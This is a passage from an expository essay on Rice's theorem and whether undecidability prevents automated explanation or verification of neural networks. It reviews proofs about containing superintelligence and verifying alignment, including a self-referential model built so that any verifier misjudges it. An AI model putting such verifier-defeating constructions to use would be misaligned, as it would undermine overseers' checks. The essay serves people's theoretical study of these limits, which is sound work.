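# Rice's theorem and the limits of automatically explaining neural networks

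## What Rice's theorem says and how it is proved

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve given unlimited time and memory. It says that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. A neural network runs on a computer as a program, and some writers hold that Rice proved that no automated process could ever explain everything a network does. Whether they are right depends on details that short statements of the theorem often leave out.

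### Programs, functions and halting

A program is a finite string of symbols, so it can be given to another program as data. It also computes a partial function, which maps each input on which the program stops to the resulting output and has no value at any input on which the program runs forever. Different programs can compute the same function, as with the many ways to compute the Fibonacci numbers. A programmer can also pad any program with instructions that don't affect its result, so every computable function has infinitely many programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites this fact as the padding lemma.

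The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It consists of a finite table of rules and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at each step. The machine is primitive, but it can compute anything a modern programming language can. The proofs rely mainly on two facts about Turing machines, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) sets out. First, the rule tables are finite strings, so one can number them M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and give them to other machines as input. Second, there is a universal machine U that can run any of them. Given a number i and an input w, U does what machine i would do on w, written U(i, w) = Mᵢ(w).

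Some programs never stop. Often the cause is a simple mistake that a decent compiler can catch, such as a rule that sends the machine back to the state it was already in. Other cases are harder to detect, such as the encyclopedia's example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. We know this machine never halts only because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, after mathematicians had worked on it for over three centuries.

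A class of yes/no questions is *decidable* if one algorithm always halts and answers all of them correctly. "Is this number prime?", asked of every whole number, is decidable. A class is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts and answers "yes" exactly when "yes" is correct, but may run forever otherwise. While such an algorithm is still running, its user cannot tell whether it will eventually answer "yes" or never halt. If a class of questions and the class of their negations are both semi-decidable, the original class is decidable, because one can run the two algorithms side by side and one of them must eventually answer "yes".

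The *halting problem* is the problem of deciding whether a given program p eventually halts on a given input w. It is semi-decidable, because if p does halt on w, running it will eventually show this. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that it is not decidable. Suppose that some procedure H decided it. Then we could write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and calls H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns "halts", q enters an endless loop, and if H returns "does not halt", q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

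Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the self-referential argument in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. He did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. A solution to that problem would yield a solution to the halting problem, and vice versa. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book brought the name "halting problem" into print. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

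### The statement

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. "Outputs the word *yes* on some input" is semantic. "Contains a loop" is not, and neither is "finishes within a second", because a programmer can slow a program down without changing its outputs. A property is *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

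With these two words the theorem is short:

> No nontrivial semantic property of programs is decidable.

In symbols, let φ_M be the partial function that program M computes, and let P be any set of partial computable functions. Then the set of programs M with φ_M in P is decidable if and only if P is empty or contains every partial computable function.

The exception for trivial properties is smaller than it looks, but it includes a few that seem substantial. *Rice's Theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Illinois, gives the example of being a language that some Turing machine with an even number of states recognises. (A machine's language is the set of strings it accepts.) Every language that any machine recognises has this property, because adding an idle state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even without changing the language. A decider for the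 property can therefore answer "yes" every time.

The theorem covers every other property of a program's input-output behaviour. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes squares, whether it gives an output on every input, or whether it computes the same function as some fixed other program. *Notes on Rice's Theorem* (Trevisan and Williams, 2012) includes two more examples, whether a machine accepts finitely or infinitely many inputs and whether it accepts only prime numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the example of an automatic grader for students' programs, which cannot be perfect if students may submit programs that run for any finite length of time. Actual graders answer an easier question, whether a program gives the right outputs on a few test inputs within a time limit.

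Rice (1953) stated the result somewhat differently. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, which grew out of a doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, describes a program by the set of numbers it outputs and proves that no nontrivial class of such sets is decidable. Rice took this to mean that there is no general method for getting any information at all about the set from the program that generates it. The next sentence in the paper, which is quoted less often, qualifies this: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

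### The proof

The usual proof is a *reduction*. It shows how to turn an algorithm that decides any nontrivial semantic property into one that solves the halting problem.

Suppose that an algorithm D decides the property "outputs the word *yes* on some input". Given the text of any program, D always halts and correctly reports whether the program has the property. Let A be a program that outputs *yes* on every input, so that A has the property.

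Now take any program M and any input w, and suppose we want to know whether M halts on w. From M, w and A, write a new program T. On an input x, T does the following:

1. It runs M on w, paying no attention to x, and throws away anything that M outputs.
2. It then runs A on x and gives A's output as its own.

We can write T by pasting three texts into a template, without understanding M. T can carry out M's rules, whatever they are, because a universal machine exists.

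Suppose M halts on w. Then, on every input x, T finishes step 1, goes on to step 2 and outputs *yes*. T computes the same function as A, only more slowly, so T has the property.

Suppose instead that M never halts on w. Then T never leaves step 1, whatever x is, so it never outputs *yes* and lacks the property.

T therefore has the property exactly when M halts on w, so running D on the text of T also determines whether M halts on w. T might run forever, but this procedure never runs it. D only takes T's text as input, and D always halts by assumption. The template and D together would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so D does not exist.

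The argument hardly depends on the word *yes*. To prove the theorem for another property, let A be some program that has the property, which must exist because the property is nontrivial. When M halts, T computes the same function as A, so T also has the property because the property is semantic, even though the two programs' texts differ. The argument would fail for a property like "has fewer than fifty lines", because A could have that property without T having it.

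The argument above assumed that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. But some properties are true of such a program, for instance "never outputs *yes*". For these, we apply the argument to the negation of the property, with A now a program that lacks the original property. This proves that the original property is undecidable too, because swapping the answers of an algorithm that decides a property gives an algorithm that decides its negation. Trevisan and Williams give the general proof, including this case, in about a page. They start from whether M accepts w rather than whether M halts on w, but the argument is otherwise the same.

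Nobody would write T for any practical purpose. The proof still holds, because a decider for all programs has to handle T too. But because it relies on such an odd program, the proof doesn't show how often practical programs will be hard to judge.

Rice's own proof was longer, but it also showed what a semi-decidable property of output sets has to look like. If any set has the property, then some finite set has it, and so does every larger set that includes the finite one and can be generated by a program. Intuitively, a procedure that answers "yes" after a finite time has used only finitely many of the program's outputs, and no later output can change the answer. The set of all numbers includes every finite set, so it has every semi-decidable property that holds of at least one set. If a nontrivial property were decidable, both it and its negation would be semi-decidable, and the set of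 all numbers would both have the property and lack it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of the way it runs. Some of these are easy to decide. The Illinois notes give two examples, "has 193 states" and "uses at most 32 tape cells when started on a blank tape". The first can be decided by counting the states, and the second by running the machine. With 32 cells and a finite table of rules, the machine can be in only finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt, move onto a 33rd cell, or return to an earlier configuration, after which it will repeat itself forever. A handout from Swarthmore College adds "accepts some string within 100 steps", which is decidable because a machine can read at most the first 100 symbols of its input in that time, and there are only finitely many strings of that length or less to try.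 Other properties of how a machine runs are undecidable even though Rice's theorem does not apply to them, such as whether it will ever write the symbol $ when started on the input 0011.

| Question, asked of all programs | Semantic and nontrivial? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it output *yes* on some input? | Yes | No, though semi-decidable |
| Does it never output *yes*? | Yes | No, and not semi-decidable |
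| Does some machine with an even number of states recognise its language? | No: semantic but trivial | Yes |
| Does it have 193 states? | No: not semantic | Yes |
| Does it accept some string within 100 steps? | No: not semantic | Yes |
| Does it ever write $ on input 0011? | No: not semantic | No |

The theorem is also about all programs, whereas a decider for a smaller class only has to be right about the programs in that class. For example, a program confined to k bits of memory, including its input and its current position in its own text, has at most 2ᵏ configurations. If it has not halted after 2ᵏ steps, it must have repeated a configuration and will never halt. The halting problem for this class is therefore decidable by running each program for 2ᵏ steps, even if 2ᵏ is far too large for anyone to do this in practice.

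Rice showed that undecidability remains even when programs are guaranteed to halt. For example, given M and w, we can construct a program S that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps and outputs *yes* if M has halted by then and *no* otherwise. S halts on every input, but it outputs *yes* on some input exactly when M halts on w. So no algorithm can decide whether an always-halting program outputs *yes* on some input. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many inputs, even though each run ends. Rice proved the general version, for every property that distinguishes between the sets of outputs of always-halting programs. He added that these properties remain undecidable even for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Some semantic questions do become decidable for always-halting programs.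 For instance, we can find out whether a program outputs *yes* on input 0 by running it on 0.

Only a question about a class of programs ("which of these programs have the property?") can be undecidable. A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because one of two very short algorithms, "print *yes*" and "print *no*", gives the right answer. The Fermat search, for example, either halts or does not, so one of the two is right about it, though for three centuries nobody knew which. As Fox stresses, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but it does not rule out settling the question for any particular program.

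However, there can be infinitely many questions about a single program if its input varies. In 1958, Davis stated the halting problem for one fixed machine at a time, with its starting configuration left open. Hamkins and Nenu point out that this version is as hard as the full problem when the machine is universal, because its inputs include the texts of all other programs. So fixing the program guarantees decidability only when there are finitely many questions about it.

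An algorithm may also be allowed to answer "don't know". Suppose a checker for "outputs *yes* on some input" runs the given program on the first thousand inputs, for a million steps each. It answers "yes" if any of these runs outputs *yes*, "no" if the program's text contains no output instruction, and "don't know" otherwise. This checker always halts and is never wrong, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem does imply that no refinement can eliminate the "don't know" answers. Infinitely many programs will always receive one, because if only finitely many did, the designer could add a table of their correct answers and would then have a decider.

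Alternatively, an algorithm may always give an answer but err in only one direction. A crude checker could flag every program whose text contains an output instruction. Many of the flagged programs would never output *yes*, but the checker would flag every program that does. Bug-finding tools often allow errors in only one direction too, though their tests are much subtler.

Semi-decision procedures are similarly lopsided, except that they fail by never answering. One can test whether a program outputs *yes* on some input by running it for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If some input produces *yes*, this procedure eventually finds it. No semi-decision procedure exists for "never outputs *yes*". Rice's theorem by itself shows only that both properties are undecidable, and both the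 Illinois notes and Harvey Mudd College's *Rice's Theorem* warn students not to expect more from it. The step about finite sets in Rice's own proof does distinguish them. A program with no outputs never outputs *yes*, so if "never outputs *yes*" were semi-decidable, it would also have to hold of every larger set of outputs, including those that contain *yes*, which is a contradiction.

### Networks, circuits and the classes P, NP and coNP

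A neural network computes a function by repeating a simple operation many times. In a basic design, each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces any negative result with zero, so the next layer receives max(0, Wh + b). Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good enough for the purpose. A *trained network* is the resulting network, with its weights fixed. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and the architecture fixes the number of steps it takes. A language model makes one forward pass for each token, a word or fragment of a word, that it produces.

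Every weight in a trained network can be inspected, but a list of billions of numbers does not explain what the network does. Interpretability researchers try to turn these numbers into an account that people can understand and check. Such an account might identify what an internal value responds to, which part of the network carries out a given behaviour, or how the output would change if someone altered a value partway through the computation. Researchers mostly try to explain selected behaviours. An *exhaustive explanation* would cover everything the network does on all permitted inputs, and the dispute about Rice's theorem is about whether any automated process could produce one.

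A *Boolean circuit* is a finite, loop-free arrangement of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes outputs from input bits, each 0 or 1. For instance, the circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) uses four gates to compute whether exactly one of a and b is 1. Unlike a program, which accepts inputs of any length, a circuit has a fixed number n of input bits and so 2ⁿ possible inputs. Interpretability papers also use the word "circuit" for the part of a network that carries out a behaviour, which is less confusingly called a "subnetwork".

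With only finitely many inputs, one can in principle try them all, and the question becomes how long it takes to get an answer. Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by this time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* begins by contrasting two problems. The first is to find out whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1, which Euclid's method does with a number of divisions at most about five times the number of digits. The second is to find out whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true. Every known method for this must search a number of cases that grows exponentially with the formula's length, at least for the worst formulas.

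*P* is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there an input on which this Boolean circuit outputs 1?" belongs to NP because such an input is itself a proof, which one can check by evaluating the circuit once. *coNP* is the class of problems in which every "no" has such a proof. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" belongs to coNP because a single counterexample proves a "no", but nobody knows a way to give a short, quickly checkable proof of every "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

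Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP. Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in the field, and the usual conjecture is that they differ. If they were the same, coNP would be the same class too, because swapping the answers of a fast algorithm for a yes/no question gives a fast algorithm for the opposite question. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains it with a puzzle about switches. Each rule in a list gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Ten switches allow about a thousand settings, and a few hundred allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to find out whether some setting satisfies every rule grows exponentially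 for any algorithm. The refutation shows that a faster method exists, but not that it runs in polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open.

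## The argument from undecidability to unexplainable networks

The argument that undecidability puts a full account of neural networks out of reach has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A full explanation of a network would settle every semantic question about it.
2. Neural networks are programs in a Turing-complete class, meaning a class whose members can between them compute everything that Turing machines can.
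3. No algorithm settles such questions for every program in a Turing-complete class.
4. So no automated process can fully explain neural networks.

Premise 3 is Rice's theorem, extended from Turing machines to other kinds of program. The extension holds if an algorithm can translate any Turing machine into a member of the class, because a decider for the class would then work for Turing machines too. The other two premises and the final step can be disputed.

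Commentators on interpretability research have defended the whole argument, usually in a few sentences. Technical papers prove narrower results about whether an algorithm can work out how to repair a system, or tell whether it is harmful or aligned. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a looser comparison in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about teaching the theory of computation. Fortnow takes Rice's theorem to mean that we can't understand anything, in general, about what Turing machines compute, but adds that we used to know how most well-designed programs worked. We have lost that advantage with neural networks, Fortnow writes, and can mostly look only at their inputs and outputs. This is an analogy rather than a deduction, because well-designed programs are also written in Turing-complete languages, so Rice's theorem can't explain why we understand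 them better than we understand networks.

### A theorem about reverse engineering

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, come closest to a proof about explanation itself, though their subject is the brain. They start from an essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and from an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor while it ran three video games. Jonas and Kording concluded that such methods might never give a meaningful understanding of a neural system, regardless of the amount of data. Gurushankar and Grover propose a stricter test of understanding, based on whether someone can change what a system does by altering as little of it as possible.

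The model is a finite network of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node stores a value from some set S. At each time step it computes a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes that link to it, and at most one symbol of the input. An *intervention* changes the function that one node computes at one time step. The reverse engineer receives a complete description of the network and a list of goals, where each goal is a set F of acceptable input-output behaviours. The reverse engineer must then produce a program that takes any goal on the list and outputs the smallest set of interventions that achieves it, or reports that no set of at most L interventions achieves it. The program can be at most M bits long, which prevents it from storing the effect of every possible intervention. It may also query an oracle up to Q times to learn whether a proposed set of interventions would achieve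 a goal.

Their Theorem 3 is that no algorithm can do this job for every network. They assume that S is infinite, that every node computes a computable function, and that at least one goal F is nontrivial. The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, it could take any network and a nontrivial goal F and produce a program that recommends interventions. If the program recommended no interventions, the network would already behave as F requires. If it recommended one or more, or reported that there is no solution, the network would not. The algorithm would therefore decide whether an arbitrary network's behaviour belongs to F, which contradicts Rice's theorem because these networks can imitate any Turing machine.

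The proof depends on the set of values, S, being infinite. If S is the set of rational numbers, a single node can store any amount of data in the digits of one number. Gurushankar and Grover use an earlier construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag to show that these networks are Turing-complete. They also prove that if S is finite, the networks can do no more than finite automata (machines with a fixed, finite memory), and the reverse-engineering problem is decidable.

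The result doesn't depend on the limit on the program's length, since the theorem holds even for M = ∞, when the program can be any length. Yet this limit was the part of the definition meant to separate understanding from brute storage. The theorem also sets Q to zero, and its proof would fail with even one query, because the oracle could report whether the unchanged network achieves the goal. So the undecidable part of the task is finding out what the network already does. The theorem doesn't show that summarising a mechanism or choosing a good intervention adds further difficulty.

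Gurushankar and Grover also give three networks that one can reverse engineer by their definition:

- In an N × N grid, a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the other. To make it come out at the node in row i and column j instead, it is enough to intervene on |i − j| nodes that connect this node to the diagonal. The program only has to keep track of two coordinates, which takes a number of bits proportional to log N.
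- The "butterfly" network delivers two bits to each of two receivers, although every link can carry only one bit. It manages this by sending a combination of the two bits, their exclusive-or, over a shared middle link. An intervention on the top link affects only the first receiver, one on the bottom link only the second, and one on the middle link both.
- The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, runs on a layered network in which each node affects 1, 2, 4 or some higher power of two of the outputs, depending on its layer. To alter a chosen set of 2ᵏ outputs, the program starts at one of them, steps back k layers, and uses one query to check the node where it arrives.

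Engineers designed all three, and each solution exploits a regular layout. The second and third also use only finitely many values, so Theorem 3 would not apply to them anyway. The brain's reward network is a much harder case. Surgeons already implant electrodes in it to treat severe depression and addiction, but neuroscientists don't know what functions its nodes compute, and the smallest effective intervention can depend on those functions. Gurushankar and Grover see no natural reason to look for minimal interventions in artificial networks, since editing a few nodes there requires no surgery.

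### Versions about harm and alignment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply computability theory to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a function Harm(R, D) that reports whether a program R, run on data D, will harm people. To show that no algorithm computes this function for all R and D, they take any Turing machine T and input I, and write a program that runs T on I and then runs a harmful routine. An isolated Turing machine harms nobody, so the program does harm exactly when T halts on I. This is the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with the harmful routine in place of the program A.

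To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that the state of the world, which is its input, can include any program for it to run. They also reject confining such a machine to a class of programs that we can check. In their view, formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be restricted in this way. At best, we would have to accept a small but nonzero rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful.

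Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume we already have a judge function J(i, o) that returns "true" if o is an acceptable output for input i. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary AI model, whether J would return "true" for all its outputs. They give both the usual reduction and a self-referential proof. If a verifier V existed, a programmer could build a model that contains V's code and runs V on the model itself. The model would give an unacceptable output if V classified it as aligned, and only acceptable outputs if V classified it as misaligned, so V would be wrong either way.

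Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". They conclude that developers should start from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property, and combine them using operations that provably preserve it, rather than try to verify whatever model training produces. Every finite combination then has the property too, which gives an infinite supply of guaranteed models. Their simplest example is a filter that passes the model's output to J and replaces any output that J rejects with a stock output that J accepts. The combined system satisfies J by construction, provided that the model always halts. Melo and colleagues therefore want halting built into the architecture, for instance through a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

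The filter works without anyone learning how the model inside it works, so it can provide guarantees rather than explanations. It is only as good as J, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the hard part in practice. Their claim that guaranteed halting makes the other nontrivial properties decidable is true of their main example, a network with fixed-length inputs, but not in general when inputs can be of unlimited length. For example, whether a program outputs *yes* on at least one input stays undecidable even among programs that always halt.

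*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with two other limits. It argues that no verifier can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). The argument relies on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete architectures and, for ordinary feedforward networks, on the NP-hardness of checking their properties, assuming that P and NP differ. Agarwal grants that language models in actual use are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, because they can take in only a limited amount of text and compute with finite precision, so only the hardness result applies to them. The most recent of these papers therefore does not assert premise 2 for the networks that people use.

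Agarwal's other limit is statistical. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system may agree with a misaligned one on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 when its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no input in that gap can't tell them apart. But a verifier that can read θ doesn't need to test any inputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof treats the verifier as if it could see only outputs. The result is therefore a limit on black-box testing, whereas interpretability researchers start from the weights.

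### Whether the theorem reaches mechanistic claims

Premise 1 connects explanation to semantic questions, but interpretability researchers mostly make *mechanistic* claims, which concern how a network arrives at its output. An example is the claim that a certain internal value indicates whether a text is in French. Such a claim is not semantic in Rice's sense, because another network could compute the same function without any such value. Nor is it purely syntactic, as a count of the layers is, because it describes what happens inside the network when it runs on various inputs.

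Fox raises this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. Given a harmless machine M, one can build a second machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does whatever M would do. The two machines give the same outputs for the same inputs, but anyone who watches the second machine's tape can read the secret. Fox concludes that safe containment is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem can't be used to prove it undecidable. Fox suspects that intelligence isn't semantic either. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers would have been the same, but people would have thought it less intelligent. In Fox's view, whether either property is decidable remains open.

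Fox is right that Rice's theorem, as stated, doesn't cover these traits, but its proof applies more widely. The proof needs only that T, the program that runs M on w and then A, has the property if M halts on w and lacks it otherwise. A property that isn't semantic can meet this condition if irrelevant work at the start makes no difference to it. Alfonseca and colleagues prove their theorem about harm this way, directly from the halting problem. Their theorem therefore holds, despite Fox's objection, for any definition of harm under which running M on w is itself harmless.

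The argument works for some properties of running time but not others. T takes longer than A by the time M takes on w, which is the same for every input x. Even if M halts, this delay can make T lack the property "always finishes within a second" when A has it. But the delay can't remove the property "has a running time that grows no faster than the square of the input's length", because a constant delay doesn't affect the rate of growth. If M never halts, T never finishes and lacks this property. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether its running time grows at most quadratically, even though this property concerns how the program computes, not what it computes.

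Theorists have generalised such observations. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) explain that Andrea Asperti proved a version of Rice's theorem for sets of programs in which, if one program belongs, so does every other program that has the same input-output behaviour and whose use of computing resources grows at the same rate. In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, Moyen and Simonsen (2019) prove a generalisation that can be applied to the time and memory that programs use. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang extended the theorem further, to a class of properties that can include a program's logical invariants, which are statements that hold whenever the program reaches a given point.

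The result closest to interpretability is in an appendix to Gurushankar and Grover. They ask whether a given node of a network is ever active, meaning that on some input, at some moment, it stores a value other than zero. For networks with infinitely many possible values, no algorithm can answer this in every case. For any Turing machine, one can construct a network that imitates it and activates its output node exactly when the machine accepts its input. An algorithm that could tell whether this node is ever active could therefore tell whether the machine accepts at least one input, which is undecidable. The appendix also addresses approximate accounts, showing that no algorithm can decide for every such network whether its output always stays within a fixed factor of some given function.

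A defender of the argument can therefore drop the word "semantic" from premise 1 and point to mechanistic questions that are undecidable for the same class of networks. Other mechanistic questions are decidable. For example, we can find out whether a node becomes active within 100 steps on a particular input by running the network for 100 steps. The undecidable mechanistic questions, like the undecidable semantic ones, concern infinitely many inputs or an unlimited number of steps.

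Premise 1 has a different weakness, because a complete mechanistic account may leave semantic questions unsettled. Before Wiles's proof, someone could have read the rules of the machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and understood its mechanism completely without knowing whether it halts. A universal Turing machine is a more extreme case. Its designer knows what every rule is for, and can summarise it by saying that it reads a description of another machine and does what that machine would do. This account is short, correct and complete, yet no algorithm can use it to decide, for every input, whether the universal machine will halt.

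So premise 1 is false if a full explanation is a complete and correct account of a mechanism. It is true if we also require a full explanation to provide a method for answering every question about the network's behaviour. But then the argument rules out only a universal method of prediction, which is less than its conclusion suggests, because people can understand a system perfectly well without having such a method. They can also predict a system without understanding it. Gurushankar and Grover cite a remark by the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli that we can simulate artificial neural networks completely, though most machine-learning researchers would readily accept that we don't understand them.

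### From all programs to one network

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow directly. Premise 3 says that no algorithm is right about every program in the class, but someone who wants to explain a network is dealing with a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this reply to Alfonseca and colleagues a month after their paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Its behaviour is easy to predict, and engineers have formally verified programs as complex as an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

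CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have to run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't conclude that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, because people have reasons for what they choose to compute. CSER accepts that the consequences of running a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice.

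The same exchange took place on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source code*. Participants discussed whether the theorem prevents one artificial agent from learning how another makes decisions by reading its code. One reply pointed out that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts. Another brought up programming languages such as Coq, whose type checker accepts a program only if it can establish that the program halts, so machines routinely prove that programs halt. A third objected that the original reasoning would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. A checker like Coq's, which always gives an answer and never accepts a program that runs forever, must reject some programs that do halt, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem. Programmers therefore have to write their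 programs in a form that the checker accepts.

These replies refute the inference from "no algorithm decides this for all programs" to "nobody can settle this for the program we have", but they don't show that anyone can settle it. Any single yes/no question about one program is trivially decidable, including "Will this network ever give a user instructions for making a nerve agent?" Decidability requires only that a correct algorithm exist, and here either "print *yes*" or "print *no*" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. It is therefore a mistake to call such a question undecidable, but knowing that it is decidable doesn't help anyone answer it.

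For a single question, it is more useful to ask what can be proved. Suppose a system of axioms and rules never proves a falsehood, and a computer can check its proofs. If the system could settle, for every program and input, whether the program halts, we could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until we found one that settled the case. Since this is impossible, there is some program and input for which the system can prove neither answer. Melo and colleagues say that many AI systems can't be proved either aligned or misaligned, and for any fixed proof system of this kind there must be programs like that. But a stronger system may settle a case that a weaker one can't, and the argument doesn't indicate that any trained network is among the hard cases.

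CSER goes further, saying that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But hard cases also turn up without such effort, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine with n states that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many symbols on the tape as any halting machine with n states can. No algorithm can recognise the busy beavers for every n. For any particular n some algorithm can, but the algorithms must become more complex, without limit, as n increases. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only up to four states. About 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had been able to prove it. These machines had turned up in a search through small machines, and nobody had designed them to be difficult. In 2024 an online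 collaboration settled all the remaining cases and gave a computer-checked proof that the five-state record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is a busy beaver. People can therefore settle such questions one at a time, though it may take decades and new ideas.

Another LessWrong post, *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag*, contains a counterargument to the reply about particular programs. A commenter there gives what they call the standard response, that we only need to decide whether the programs we build are aligned, and then asks whether the real difficulty is to prove that a single AI is aligned across all possible states of the world. The post distinguishes between two statements. The first is that every situation s has a correct action a, or ∀s ∃a R(s, a). The second is that a single policy f gives a correct action in every situation, or ∃f ∀s R(s, f(s)). If the policy has to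 be an algorithm, the second doesn't follow from the first. In the halting problem, for example, every instance has a correct answer, but no algorithm gives them all. One can limit the range of situations, but according to the post, one then has to justify the claim that the limits still capture what "alignment" was supposed to mean.

The rejoinder is correct that questions about a fixed program can still involve the word "all", because the program faces an open-ended range of inputs. How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. "Are all this network's outputs acceptable?" is still a single question. If there are infinitely many inputs, no amount of testing can confirm a "yes", but a proof might. Agarwal mentions sorting algorithms, which we trust because someone has proved that they correctly sort every one of the infinitely many possible lists. An unlimited environment therefore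 doesn't prevent us in principle from proving a chosen property of a chosen system, though it can be a serious obstacle in practice, particularly if nobody can state exactly which outputs are acceptable.

An exhaustive explanation must cover what the network does on every permitted input, so it has to answer an unlimited series of questions about a single program. If that program is universal and its inputs can be of any length, those questions include the entire halting problem, even though the program is fixed. CSER's reply defends the possibility of proving particular properties of particular systems, but it leaves the argument against exhaustive explanation intact for any system that really is universal.

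Premise 2, that neural networks form a Turing-complete class, remains in doubt. Gurushankar and Grover obtained such a class only by letting each node take infinitely many values, and Alfonseca and colleagues assumed universality outright. Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers have finite memory. They answer that checking every state of one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it. But this argument concerns how large a computer the check would need, whereas Rice's theorem concerns what no computer can decide, however large. A trained network stores each of its numbers in a limited number of bits and completes a forward pass in a fixed number of steps, so it is not obvious that the theorem applies to it.

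## The reply that a trained network is a finite circuit

The usual reply to the argument rejects premise 2. Rice's theorem applies to classes of programs that can run for any length of time on inputs of any length, whereas a single forward pass has a bounded running time and a bounded input length. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of their undecidability proof. A feedforward network has finitely many layers, each of which does a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, one can check its output on all 2ᴸ of them. For such a network, they write, alignment is "decidable, though intractable".

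### Unrolling a forward pass

Suppose a network stores every number in p bits. Multiplication then takes 2p bits as input and gives p bits as output, so we can write it as a table with 2²ᵖ rows and build the table from gates. For each row, an AND gate outputs 1 only when the input bits match that row, with NOT gates supplying the negated bits. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates of the rows in which that bit is 1. This is wasteful, since 16-bit numbers need a table of about 4.3 billion rows, whereas a processor multiplies them with a few thousand gates. But the method works for every operation in the network, including exponentials and square roots, as long as the numbers have a fixed length.

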